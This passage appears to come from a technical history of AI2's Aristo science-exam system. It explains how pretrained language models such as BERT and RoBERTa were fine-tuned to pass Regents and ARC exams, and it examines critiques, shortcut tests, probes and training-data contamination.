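On the 500 OpenBookQA test questions, Multee scored 55.8%, compared with 47.6% for taking the highest sentence score and 42.6% for joining the sentences. Multee's score fell to 50.6% without the relevance weights, and to 42.2% without first training the entailment model on SNLI and a similar set, which together have nearly a million sentence pairs.

Multee then became one of Aristo's solvers. In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that it scored 37.4% on ARC's Challenge test set and 64.7% on the Easy one. On the 632 questions from New York's 12th-grade exam, it scored 56.0%, 9 points more than PMI, the best of the older solvers. On the 4th- and 8th-grade Regents questions, it scored within about 3 points of PMI. By November 2018, however, a fine-tuned language model already led the ARC leaderboard, with 42.3% on the Challenge set.

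## How did pretrained language models pass the exam in 2019?

The program that led the ARC leaderboard in November 2018 started from GPT, a neural network that OpenAI had trained to predict words in books totaling about 800 million words. Researchers at Cornell University and Tencent then trained it further on exam questions (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2018, *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies*). AI2 did much the same in 2019 with two later networks, BERT and RoBERTa. On the 119 held-out 8th-grade Regents questions, the solver built on RoBERTa scored 88.2% by itself, compared with 69.1% for the best of Aristo's older solvers. All the solvers together scored 91.6%.

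### Training on hidden words

Exam questions are scarce because a person has to write each one. Ordinary text is plentiful, and a program can make questions from it without anyone labeling the answers. If the program hides the last word of "Heat makes ice melt", the hidden word is the right answer.

Pretraining repeats this exercise billions of times. At each step the network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the hidden word. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, how words are used and a fair number of facts. Fine-tuning starts from these weights instead of random ones and continues the training on a few thousand examples of a particular task.

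AI2 had a part in one of the early successes. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), at AI2 and the University of Washington, presented ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained one network to predict each word from the words before it and another to predict it from the words after it, on about 30 million sentences. For a sentence of N words t₁ to t_N, training maximised:

Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N) ]

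The first term is the log probability of word k given the words to its left, and the second is its log probability given the words to its right.

To use ELMo, a researcher runs a sentence through both networks and takes the vectors that their layers compute for each word. These vectors depend on the whole sentence, so "plates" gets different numbers in "crustal plates" and "dinner plates", whereas Turney's embeddings gave it the same numbers. Peters and colleagues froze the pretrained weights and added the new vectors to existing programs for six language tasks. Errors fell by 6% to 25%, depending on the task. Each task still needed its own specially designed program, and ELMo only improved that program's input.

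GPT removed most of the task-specific design. OpenAI fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on each task and added only a small output layer. GPT was a transformer, in which each layer recomputes every word's vector as a weighted mixture of other words' vectors. The weights depend on the words themselves. But GPT worked from left to right, so a word's vector could include information only from the words before it.

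### BERT and RoBERTa

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), at Google, removed this restriction in *BERT*. A network trained to predict the next word can't use the words that come after it, because the answer is among them. BERT's training procedure instead picks 15% of the words in a passage at random and replaces most of them with blanks. Because real text has no blanks, it replaces a tenth of the chosen words with random words and leaves another tenth unchanged. The network is trained to recover all the chosen words from the text on both sides. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the original document. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

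Devlin and colleagues tested how much two-sided context mattered by training an otherwise similar network from left to right. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, compared with 87.9 for the two-sided version. Adding a layer that restored some of the right-hand context raised the left-to-right network's score to 84.9.

They also found that larger networks did better even on tasks with little training data. On a task with 3,600 examples, accuracy rose from 79.8% with three layers to 87.8% with 24 wider layers. This went against the usual expectation that a small training set calls for small models, which the Kaggle winner Chaim Linhart had acted on in 2016. Pretraining sets nearly all of a network's weights before fine-tuning begins, so much less has to be learned from the few examples.

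RoBERTa kept BERT's design but changed its training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), mostly at Facebook, argued in *RoBERTa* that Google had stopped training BERT far too early. They used much larger batches of text, chose new words to hide on every pass, and dropped the task of judging whether two passages were consecutive. Devlin and colleagues had reported that dropping this task hurt performance, but Liu and colleagues found that it made no difference or helped slightly. They also added 144 GB of news articles, stories and Web pages to BERT's 16 GB of text, and trained for longer.

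| Network (all with 24 layers) | Text | SQuAD 2.0 score | Accuracy on an entailment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | 81.8 | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa, same text | 16 GB | 87.3 | 89.0% |
| RoBERTa, more text | 160 GB | 87.7 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa, three times as many steps | 160 GB | 88.7 | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa, five times as many steps | 160 GB | 89.4 | 90.2% |

(SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage does not answer.)

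Most of the improvement came before the extra text was added. The second row reflects more than a change in training recipe, though, because by then RoBERTa had trained on about three times as many passages as BERT, counting repeats. Liu and colleagues thought even their longest run had stopped too soon.

Pretraining took a lot of computation. The shortest RoBERTa run used 1,024 graphics processors for about a day. But both companies released their trained networks, so AI2 only had to fine-tune them, which for BERT took a few hours on a single processor.

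### AristoBERT, step by step

One OpenBookQA question asks what a magnet will stick to, and the options are a belt buckle, a wooden table, a plastic cup and a paper plate. AristoBERT handles it as follows.

It begins with the same text search as the IR solver but keeps up to ten sentences for each option. For the belt buckle, a good search might return one sentence about magnets attracting iron and another about buckles being made of iron.

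The system then joins the retrieved sentences, the question and the option into one text, with a marker at the start and separators between the parts. BERT processes this text in 24 layers. Each layer mixes the vectors of all the words, so "iron" in one sentence can affect the vector for "buckle" in the option, and vice versa. Unlike with TableILP and TupleInf, nobody specified which words should match or how facts should connect.

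At the end, the solver takes only the vector of the opening marker, a list of 1,024 numbers. It multiplies each by a weight learned in fine-tuning and adds the results, which gives one number for the option. The other three options go through the same process separately, each with its own sentences. A softmax turns the four outputs z₁ to z₄ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the outputs for the magnet question are 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and −1.0:

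| Option | Output (invented) | exp(output) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt buckle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| Wooden table | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| Plastic cup | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| Paper plate | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The solver picks the belt buckle. During training, the procedure also computes a loss, which is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. Here that probability is about 0.70, so the loss is about 0.35. If the right answer had been the paper plate, the loss would have been 3.35.

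Training then changes all of BERT's weights slightly to reduce the loss. The push on each output equals the gap between its probability and its target, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. In this example, the belt buckle's output gets an upward push of 0.30, and the others get downward pushes of 0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. The network therefore changes very little after a confident right answer and a lot after a confident wrong one. This training requires only the answer key. Khot and colleagues could not train their rule weights in 2015 partly because a key doesn't give the right chain of rules, but AristoBERT has no explicit chain to correct.

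Devlin and colleagues had already used this method of giving each option one score on SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. BERT scored 86.3%, GPT 78.0% and the best program using ELMo 59.2%. AI2 added the retrieved sentences, trained three versions of BERT and combined their predictions. The first version distinguished capital letters from lowercase ones, and the second did not. The third, a later release from Google, was pretrained by hiding whole words, whereas the original sometimes hid only parts of words.

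### English exams before science exams

AristoBERT's fine-tuning had two stages, and the first had nothing to do with science.

| Stage | Question set | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | RACE | 87,866 |
| 2 | OpenBookQA | 4,957 |
| 2 | ARC, Easy | 2,251 |
| 2 | ARC, Challenge | 1,119 |
| 2 | Regents, 12th grade (Living Environment) | 665 |

RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a collection of English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question comes with a passage and four options. In one passage, a girl in an English village hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford the postage. She later explains that her fiancé had put signs on the envelope, so she knew his news without opening it. One question is why she handed the letter back, and two of the options are that she had no money and that she already knew what the letter said.

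RACE questions are good practice for an exam solver because the answer often isn't a phrase in the passage. Lai and colleagues paid online workers to label 500 of them, and 59% of the labels were for reasoning within or across sentences, compared with about 20% for SQuAD in an earlier study. RACE also has the same form as AristoBERT's input, with a text, a question and an option, and it is nearly ten times as large as all four science sets combined.

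AI2 got the idea of training on RACE first from Sun and colleagues, who had measured its effect on GPT. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2019), at Tencent and two universities, then trained BERT in the same order in *Improving Question Answering with External Knowledge*. Both groups gave the network up to 50 retrieved sentences per answer option.

| System | ARC Easy, 2,376 questions | ARC Challenge, 1,172 | OpenBookQA, 500 |
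|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, science questions only | 54.0% | 30.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT, RACE first | 57.0% | 38.2% | 52.0% |
| BERT, RACE first | 71.9% | 44.1% | 64.8% |
| BERT, RACE first, pooled corpora and Wikipedia | 74.7% | 46.1% | 67.0% |
| The same, trained on all three science sets | 72.3% | 53.7% | 68.0% |

Training GPT on English exams raised its score on the Challenge science questions by 7.9 points, well outside the margin of error. The smaller gain on OpenBookQA was ten questions and could be due to chance. Replacing GPT with BERT raised scores on all three sets, most on the Easy questions.

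In the last row, training on the other science sets as well raised the Challenge score by 7.6 points but lowered the Easy score by 2.4. Pan and colleagues attributed the drop to the added questions being harder than the Easy ones. They could pick the better version for each test, but Aristo used the same trained system on every exam, so AI2 had to use the training mixture that worked best overall.

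Sun and colleagues added techniques to GPT that were modelled on the habits of good readers. One, similar to highlighting, added a learned signal to words in the passage that also appeared in the question or option. The techniques raised GPT's score on the Challenge set from 38.2% to 40.7%, and combining two such models raised it to 42.3%, then the highest on the leaderboard. Pan and colleagues' BERT later beat that score without any of these techniques, so the better pretrained network mattered more than the added techniques.

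### AristoRoBERTa and the final combination

For its next solver, AristoRoBERTa, AI2 replaced BERT with RoBERTa and used similar fine-tuning steps. Liu and colleagues had shown that RoBERTa scored 83.2% on RACE's test questions, compared with 72.0% for BERT. AristoRoBERTa combines two versions, one fine-tuned on RACE first and one that skipped that step.

Aristo then had eight solvers: IR, PMI, ACME, TupleInf, Multee, the two language-model solvers, and one that attempted only questions about how more or less of one thing affects another. This last solver used BERT and a collection of 50,000 sentences such as "A sunscreen with a higher SPF protects the skin longer." AI2 had already dropped the MLN and table solvers.

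The solvers' scores are not directly comparable. A search engine might give an option 38 points, while PMI gives it 0.4 and AristoBERT gives it −1.0. Clark and colleagues dealt with this using two logistic regression steps, both trained on questions with known answers.

In the first step, each solver gets a regression of its own. Its inputs for option i are the raw score sᵢ and two versions of it that take the other options into account:

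- the option's share of the total, sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ
- the softmax, exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Some solvers supply a few further features. If f(k, i) is the list of inputs from solver k for option i, and β(k) is the list of learned weights for that solver, the result is a calibrated confidence between 0 and 1:

c(k, i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(k) · f(k, i)))

The second regression takes only these calibrated confidences and learns one weight w(k) for each solver:

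C(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ w(k) c(k, i)))

Aristo answers with the option that has the highest C(i). The first step puts the solvers on a common scale, and the second determines how much each one counts. Clark and colleagues found that the two steps gave more reliable predictions than a single regression over every feature, which would have had to learn many more weights from limited data.

The language-model solvers received the largest weights. In an invented example, AristoRoBERTa has a weight of 4, and IR and PMI have a weight of 1 each. AristoRoBERTa gives option A a confidence of 0.60 and option B 0.40, while IR gives them 0.3 and 0.5 and PMI gives them 0.2 and 0.6. The weighted sums are 2.9 for A and 2.7 for B, so the combined answer is A. If AristoRoBERTa's confidences had been 0.52 and 0.48, the sums would have been 2.58 and 3.02, and the two older solvers would have changed the answer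 to B. With weights like these, the older solvers change the answer mainly when the language model is nearly undecided.

### The scores

The first version of Clark and colleagues' paper, from September 2019, gave each solver's score on five held-out test sets, except for the specialist solver, which was left out because it skips most questions.

| Solver | Regents 4th grade, 109 questions | Regents 8th grade, 119 | Regents 12th grade, 632 | ARC Easy, 2,376 | ARC Challenge, 1,172 |
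|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | 64.5% | 66.6% | 41.2% | 74.5% | n/a |
| PMI | 66.3% | 69.1% | 47.0% | 77.8% | n/a |
| ACME | 67.9% | 67.7% | 41.6% | 66.6% | 20.4% |
| TupleInf | 63.5% | 61.4% | 35.4% | 57.7% | 23.7% |
| Multee | 69.7% | 68.9% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 37.4% |
| AristoBERT | 86.2% | 86.6% | 75.5% | 81.8% | 57.6% |
| AristoRoBERTa | 88.1% | 88.2% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 64.6% |
| All solvers | 89.9% | 91.6% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 64.3% |

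(IR and PMI have no Challenge score because AI2 had built that set from questions they both got wrong.)

On the 8th-grade exam, PMI missed about 37 of the 119 questions and AristoRoBERTa missed 14. The five solvers without a pretrained language model scored between 61% and 69%, whether they matched words, optimised a support graph or combined entailment judgements. AristoBERT scored more than 17 points higher than the best of them.

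Among the Regents exams, the gap was widest in 12th-grade biology, where AristoRoBERTa got 166 more of the 632 questions right than Multee, the best of those five solvers. RoBERTa's advantage over BERT was also larger on the harder sets, about 7 points on the 12th-grade and Challenge questions and 2 points or less on the others. More training on more text probably helps most when questions use rarer words and facts.

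Clark and colleagues noted that the state counts an overall score above 85% as meeting its standards "with Distinction". That score combines the written exam and laboratory work in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so Aristo's marks on NDMC questions are only loosely comparable with it.

### What the other solvers added

Adding the other seven solvers to AristoRoBERTa gained four questions out of 119 in 8th grade and two out of 109 in 4th grade, differences too small to be statistically significant. On the 12th-grade exam the gain was eight questions out of 632. On the Challenge set the whole system got three fewer questions right than AristoRoBERTa alone. The gains can't all be credited to the older methods, because the other seven solvers include AristoBERT.

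Neither half of ARC reliably shows how much the ensemble helped, because AI2 sorted the questions by whether the IR or PMI solver answered them correctly. Questions that at least one of them got right went into the Easy set, so the two solvers were bound to look useful there, and the full system beat AristoRoBERTa by 4 points, or about 98 questions. Both solvers were wrong on every Challenge question by construction, so they could only push the ensemble toward wrong answers on that set.

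Combining the Easy and Challenge scores in the table removes the bias and gives overall scores of about 52% for PMI, 76.8% for AristoRoBERTa and 79.5% for the whole system on all 3,548 ARC test questions. The other solvers therefore added nearly 3 points, a small but probably real gain. PMI's Easy score, only 5 points behind AristoRoBERTa's, made it look stronger than it was, since the gap over the whole of ARC was about 25 points.

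### Retrieval inside the new method

Text search lost most of its importance as a solver but still supplied the sentences that AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa used. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of sentences mattered. BERT scored 39.4% on the Challenge set with sentences from only Wikipedia pages related to the questions, 44.1% with sentences from the ARC Corpus, and 45.0% with both.

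One Challenge question asks why Mercury's surface ranges from 465°C in sunlight to −180°C in darkness. The answer is that the planet lacks an atmosphere to hold heat. "Mercury" is also a metal, so Pan and colleagues' program first identified which Wikipedia article the word referred to. The article on the planet states that Mercury has almost no atmosphere to retain heat and that its temperature varies more over a day than any other planet's. With that sentence in the input, the network only has to connect two similar statements.

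The retrieved sentences were often worse than this. On the Challenge questions, the IR solver's best match was for a wrong option every time, apart from a few ties. AristoRoBERTa started from the results of the same kind of search and still answered 64.6% of these questions correctly, so it was not just picking the option whose sentences shared the most words with the question. Some of the information it needed must have come from pretraining, or from retrieved sentences that IR had ranked lower. The published scores don't separate these two sources.

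Many of the remaining mistakes still came from poor retrieval. Clark and colleagues examined 30 questions that AristoRoBERTa had answered incorrectly, and for 17 of them no retrieved sentence supported the right answer.

### Three newer exams

AI2 had worked with Regents questions for six years, so its choices of corpus, solvers and settings might have become tailored to those exams, even though it kept the test questions hidden. Clark and colleagues checked for this using the exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in any of its question sets. Aristo scored 92.86% on the 4th-grade NDMC questions and 93.33% on the 8th-grade ones, slightly higher than on the main test sets.

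Three exams contain only a few dozen such questions per grade, so the margin of error is about 7 points either way. The check can rule out a drop like TableILP's, which was more than 20 points on unseen years of the exam, but not a drop of a few points.

New York publishes its past exams online, so the 160 GB of text used to pretrain RoBERTa, much of it from the Web, may have included old questions with their answers. The 2019 exams are the least likely to have been included, because pupils take them towards the end of the school year and the news articles in the training text stop in February 2019. The 2017 and 2018 exams could have been included, and Clark and colleagues gave only an average score over the three years.

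## Was the 2019 system reasoning about science?

Aristo's language models had learned a great deal about what words mean and which facts go together, which helped on questions that text search got wrong. They did much worse on questions that required several steps or counting. Clark and colleagues wrote that nobody had a precise enough notion of reasoning to settle whether Aristo was reasoning, but they thought it had learned something about the world and how to manipulate that knowledge, "albeit neither symbolically nor discretely".

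### What "any fool knows"

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had argued from the start that exam marks could not settle the question either. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, pointed out that examiners leave out whatever every pupil already knows, such as that a watermelon doesn't fit into a sandwich bag even if you fold it, that you can't see anything with your eyes closed, and that opening a window when it is cold outside makes the room colder. A child who does well in science certainly knows these things, but a computer with the same mark may not.

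Davis also examined the Regents exam for 4th grade, and agreed that nearly every question involved the everyday world. He thought the biology questions had some value as a test of machines, but called the exam "entirely inadequate" as a test of basic physics, because it had few physics questions and some of them were wrong. A program that knew more physics could be marked wrong on the question about a bicycle that moves faster on a smooth road, where the official answer is "less friction". Davis objected that a bicycle wheel rolls without sliding, so extra friction with the road should hardly matter, and that a rough road slows the rider through the up-and-down movement it causes.

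Another question gave the noon temperature on four Wednesdays in March as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the temperature on the fifth. The expected answer is 54. Davis noted that a program needs only one rule about number sequences to get this right, but that recognizing that the question makes no sense is much harder. (The question offers no answer options, so it would not have counted towards Aristo's scores.) He feared that such questions would lead researchers to build good test-takers instead of good reasoners.

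Clark and Etzioni replied that exams test common sense indirectly. In one question, a student reaches into a bag of smooth objects without looking and has to identify one of their properties: shape, color, ability to reflect light or ability to conduct electricity. To answer, pupils need to know that touch detects shape, that color can't be felt, and that a bag filled with objects contains them, which are facts as obvious as the ones about the watermelon.

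The reply describes how a person would answer. A program might instead pick "shape" because the word often appears near "feel" and "hand". Davis had made the same point about the roller-skating question, which Clark had analyzed as a chain of four facts. Davis suspected that children simply remember skating, and that a program could look up how often schools hold skating races on each surface.

In 2016 Davis proposed a replacement called SQUABU (Science Questions Appraising Basic Understanding), made of questions that any ten-year-old should find easy. In two of them, Joe picks up a closed jar from a table, shakes it and puts it back. The peanuts start in the jar in one question and on the table in the other, and both ask where they are at the end. The two questions use almost the same words but have different answers, so a program that relied on word associations would probably get one of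 them wrong. The Regents exam contains few such pairs, so a high mark on it is weaker evidence of understanding.

### What the answer options gave away

To test whether a model could choose answers without seeing the questions, AI2 trained a new version of AristoRoBERTa on the answer options alone. It scored 37.11% over all the test sets, with scores between 36% and 39% on the 4th-grade, 8th-grade and ARC questions and 47.9% on the 12th-grade questions, which have longer answers.

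A program that knew 16% of the answers and guessed the rest would also average about 37%. The options therefore contain some clues, but far too few to explain scores of 80% or 90%. By comparison, a much smaller network had answered about half of the OpenBookQA questions from the options alone. Clark and colleagues attributed the difference to who wrote the questions, since professional examiners choose wrong answers more carefully than paid online workers do.

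The test detects only clues within the answer options. It misses shortcuts that also use the question, such as choosing the option whose words most often appear near the question's words.

Later models do much better when given only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the options of ARC questions and let them reason before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% right. The researchers sorted 180 of the models' written reasoning traces by strategy and found that some relied on superficial cues. One question was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen.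 When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle and was wrong.

More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose the wrong one. Meta's LLaMA, an earlier model, could also infer questions to some extent. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), it wrote a question to fit each set of ARC options. Its question matched the original in 28% of cases, and in another 57% it was a different question that one of the options answered.

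Reasoning traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treated theirs as soft evidence after checking their reliability in three ways. They also could not rule out that the models had seen ARC questions in training. But if they are right, a model can score high without the question because it knows science, as well as because the options are badly written. The 37% would then reflect the limits of AristoRoBERTa as much as the quality of the exam.

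### Four more wrong answers

Another AI2 test made the questions harder by adding four wrong answers to the usual four choices. For each question, a program collected about 100 candidates from the correct answers to other questions, choosing ones of similar length and punctuation. AristoRoBERTa then scored the candidates, and the four with the highest scores became the extra choices.

AristoRoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than 40 points on the eight-option questions. Clark and colleagues called this test unfair because they had picked the options that confused the system. After they trained it further on questions made in the same way, its overall accuracy recovered to 59.5%, compared with 69.1% on the original questions.

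Some of the remaining drop comes from the lower odds of guessing correctly, which fall from 25% with four options to 12.5% with eight. The last column below gives the score AristoRoBERTa would get with eight options if it either knew an answer or guessed at random, and if the new options misled it no more than the old ones.

| Test set | Four options | Eight options, after retraining | Eight options, if only guessing got harder |
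|---|---|---|---|
| Regents 4th grade, 109 questions | 87.1% | 76.1% | 85% |
| Regents 8th grade, 119 | 78.9% | 76.4% | 75% |
| Regents 12th grade, 632 | 75.3% | 58.0% | 71% |
| ARC Easy, 2,376 | 74.1% | 65.7% | 70% |
| ARC Challenge, 1,172 | 55.5% | 47.7% | 48% |
| All | 69.1% | 59.5% | 64% |

(The four-option scores are lower than AristoRoBERTa's usual ones because AI2 used a single model here and, to save computation, searched for sentences using only the question.)

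By this rough calculation, guessing explains about half of the overall drop. The 8th-grade and Challenge scores fell no further than guessing would explain. The added options lowered the 12th-grade score by 13 points more than that, so the system's knowledge of high-school biology was probably less secure than its score suggested.

Some of AristoRoBERTa's errors would surprise a teacher. Asked to name the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, it correctly chose "weather" over friction, light and force. When joule, gradient, trench and "add heat" were added as options, it chose "gradient". A pupil who knows what weather is would not change the answer. AristoRoBERTa could choose "weather" over three unrelated words, but its grasp of the definition was not firm enough to reject "gradient".

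### Scoring one option at a time

AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa processed each answer option separately, which is a disadvantage on some questions. Recent work suggests how large that disadvantage can be.

*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as one option. Puppy is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse. Borchmann used the language model GPT-4o to sort the ARC questions and found that 21% of the Easy set and 31% of the Challenge set were hard to answer without seeing the other options. The higher share in the Challenge set is to be expected, because the IR and PMI solvers that AI2 used to divide ARC also scored each option separately, so both were more likely to fail on questions that need a comparison.

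Later models scored much higher on the Challenge set when researchers showed them all four answer options together instead of having them rate each one separately. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, rose from 64% to 93%. Scores on the Easy set rose much less, and for some models the gap between the two sets shrank to about a sixth of its original size. On OpenBookQA, the same change raised Llama's score from 48% to 89%. Much of the Challenge set's apparent difficulty for these models therefore came from how researchers had tested them.

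Aristo probably lost less from scoring answers separately than Borchmann's models did. Those models had no training for this method, which compared how probable each answer was as a continuation of the question. AristoRoBERTa had trained on thousands of exam questions, using a softmax to compare its scores for the four answers, so it could learn to give heavier animals higher scores whenever a question was about mass. It would still need a consistent scale for every property that a question might mention, whereas a pupil only has to compare four animals. Some of AristoRoBERTa's errors on the Challenge set, where it scored 64.6%, probably came from this difficulty and are weak evidence about its knowledge of science.

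The options also help clarify what a question means. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) describes a version of ARC without options, for which people wrote their own answers. Their instructions included the exam question "Sleet, rain, snow, and hail are forms of", with "weather", "bad weather" and "precipitation" as sample answers. A multiple-choice exam can accept only one of these, and pupils can see from the options how precise to be. A system that has only chosen between options has not shown that it could produce the answer itself.

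### Thirty wrong answers

Of the 30 AristoRoBERTa mistakes that Clark and colleagues examined, 17 (57%) were on questions for which the search had found no supporting sentence. Eight (27%) were on reading-comprehension questions, which pupils answer mainly from information in the question. In four cases (13%), the search had found good support for the right answer, but AristoRoBERTa chose another option. In one case (3%), the retrieved text supported a wrong option.

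One question it missed is about the difference between an eagle and a pelican. Many texts describe one bird or the other, but few compare them. A program has to find a fact about each bird and determine that the facts differ, and a search that looks for one sentence at a time is poorly suited to this.

These figures suggest that missing facts caused more errors than faulty use of facts. But with only 30 questions, the 57% has a margin of error of about 18 points. It also needs to be compared with the search's failure rate on questions that AristoRoBERTa answered correctly. If the search failed just as often on those, the lack of a supporting sentence can't explain the errors. AristoRoBERTa often did well without one, since it could also draw on what it had learned in pretraining.

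The reading-comprehension errors are harder to attribute to the search, because the information was already in the question. The four cases in which AristoRoBERTa had good evidence but did not use it are also harder to attribute to the search. Together, these two groups make up 40% of the sample.

### Probing single skills

An exam question usually tests several skills at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. Researchers therefore also wrote probes, large sets of artificial questions that each test one skill. Clark and colleagues tested Aristo on five kinds of probe without training it on them.

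| Skill | What it involves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Handling words such as "not" | 94% |
| Conjunction | Handling statements joined by "and" | 80–98% |
| Polarity | Tracking whether a change makes something go up or down | 67.1% |
| Factuality | Judging whether an event that a sentence mentions really happened | 66.5% |
| Counting | Working out how many things there are | 6% |

Negation had defeated the older IR and TupleInf solvers, so a score of 94% is a real advance.

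Polarity matters more for science. A sunscreen with a lower SPF protects the skin for a shorter time, so if a question says "higher" instead of "lower", the answer has to change. Many exam questions have this form, including the one about the brightness of stars that all three winners of the 2016 contest got wrong. Aristo scored 67.1%, so it often got the direction of a change wrong.

Aristo's counting score is lower than random guessing would give on any question with 16 or fewer options, so something must have made it favor wrong numbers. School science rarely requires counting, which explains how Aristo could still score 91.6% on the 8th-grade exam.

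Both high and low scores on probes can mislead. A program may have the skill but fail because it isn't used to the wording, since people write exam questions and a template writes the probes. It may also succeed by finding a pattern that the template left in the answer options. Richardson and Sabharwal (2019), in *What Does My QA Model Know?*, designed their probes at AI2 with both problems in mind.

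They used WordNet and a dictionary to generate more than 300,000 five-option questions about the meanings of words. Some questions ask for a definition or a synonym. Others ask for a more general term, such as "garment" for "trousers", or a more specific one, such as "crash landing" for "arrival". The rest ask which sense a word has in a given sentence. Science exams often require pupils to know that one thing is a kind of another.

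The main system was RoBERTa, trained first on the RACE English exams and then on about 35,000 science questions, much as AI2 had trained AristoRoBERTa. Richardson and Sabharwal tested it on the probes without further training, then again after training it on up to 3,000 of them. They also trained a version on the answer options alone, to check for patterns in them.

| Probe | Options only | Before training on probes | After training on probes | People |
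|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 28.6% | 77.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |
| Synonyms | 40.1% | 64.2% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| More general term | 57.3% | 71.0% | 87.7% | 96% |
| More specific term | 37.5% | 58.6% | 89.4% | 95.5% |
| Sense of a word | 31.7% | 55.1% | 85.9% | 95.6% |

(Guessing earns about 20%. The human scores in the last three rows come from smaller sets that the researchers had checked.)

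Before it had seen any probes, RoBERTa scored far above guessing on all five. An older kind of neural network, trained on the same science questions, scored between 25% and 33%. RoBERTa therefore knew a great deal about word meanings, and it probably learned this in pretraining, since the science questions taught the older network little. Training on the probes lowered its score on the science questions by only one or two points, and 100 examples were enough to improve its probe scores greatly. Richardson and Sabharwal took this as a sign that RoBERTa already had the knowledge and only had to learn the format. The results for more general terms are the least reliable, because more than half of those probes could be answered from the options alone.

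RoBERTa did worse when a question required more steps. WordNet arranges concepts in a hierarchy of "is a kind of" links, so a more specific term may be one or several steps below the original. Following these links is about the simplest inference there is, and every link follows the same rule. Before training on the probes, RoBERTa's accuracy on questions with closely related wrong options fell from 47% at one step to 15%, below chance, at four steps. Training raised accuracy at every distance, but it still fell as the distance grew.

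Accuracy also fell when the wrong options were closer to the right answer, from 88% with random options to 64% with the nearest terms above and below it in the hierarchy. The "gradient" error on the weather question fits this pattern, as does the drop AI2 found when it added wrong options that the system was likely to pick.

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested whether the system was consistent. They grouped the questions by concept and counted a group as correct only if RoBERTa answered every question in it correctly. After training on the probes, RoBERTa got 75% of the definition groups right but only 36.7% of the groups about more specific terms. The second figure is low partly because those groups average about 11 questions. A program that got 81% of single questions right, with its errors scattered at random, would complete only about 10% of them. RoBERTa's errors were more concentrated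 than that, as a pupil's would be, but it still got at least one question wrong on most of these concepts.

None of these probes tests whether a system can picture a situation and work out what would happen in it, as Davis's question about the peanuts does. Richardson and Sabharwal also warned that such tests show only a system's answers and that artificial questions can contain patterns their authors missed.

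### Could the answers have been in the training text?

If RoBERTa's pretraining text included old exam questions with their answers, the model could have memorized some answers instead of working them out.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measured how common this problem is in more recent training text. Their program takes every 50-character string that starts at the beginning of a word in a test question, and calculates the share that appears in a collection of text:

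η = (strings found at least once) / (all strings in the question)

A question is "clean" if η is below 20% and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. Of ARC's Challenge questions, 1.4% were dirty in the Pile, a 1.3 TB collection from 2020, and 32.6% were dirty in DCLM-baseline, a newer 17 TB collection. The figures for two large Web crawls from early 2025 were 11.9% and 4.0%. Xu and colleagues studied 24 benchmarks and found that most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer.

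A high score on the Challenge set may partly reflect memory in models trained on recent Web text. This is less likely for RoBERTa, because its 160 GB of training text was about an eighth the size of the Pile and dated from 2019 or earlier, when fewer copies of ARC could have spread. At the Pile's rate, RoBERTa's text would have contained about 16 of the 1,172 Challenge test questions, but AristoRoBERTa answered about 320 more test questions correctly than Multee, the best solver without a pretrained language model. However, the method finds only close copies, and nobody knows the rate for RoBERTa's text.

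BERT provides better evidence because its pretraining text, books and Wikipedia, is unlikely to contain many Regents questions. AristoBERT still scored 86.6% on the 8th-grade exam, answering only two fewer questions correctly than AristoRoBERTa. Leaked questions in RoBERTa's Web text therefore can't explain most of the gain over the older solvers on that exam. They could explain a small part of RoBERTa's larger lead of about 7 points over BERT on the 12th-grade and Challenge questions.

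Both systems also received sentences from AI2's own Web corpus, which might have included exam questions too. But the IR solver, which searched the same corpus for sentences matching the question and an option, scored only 66.6% in 8th grade and 41.2% in 12th grade. If the corpus had contained many of the questions with their answers, the IR solver should have scored higher.

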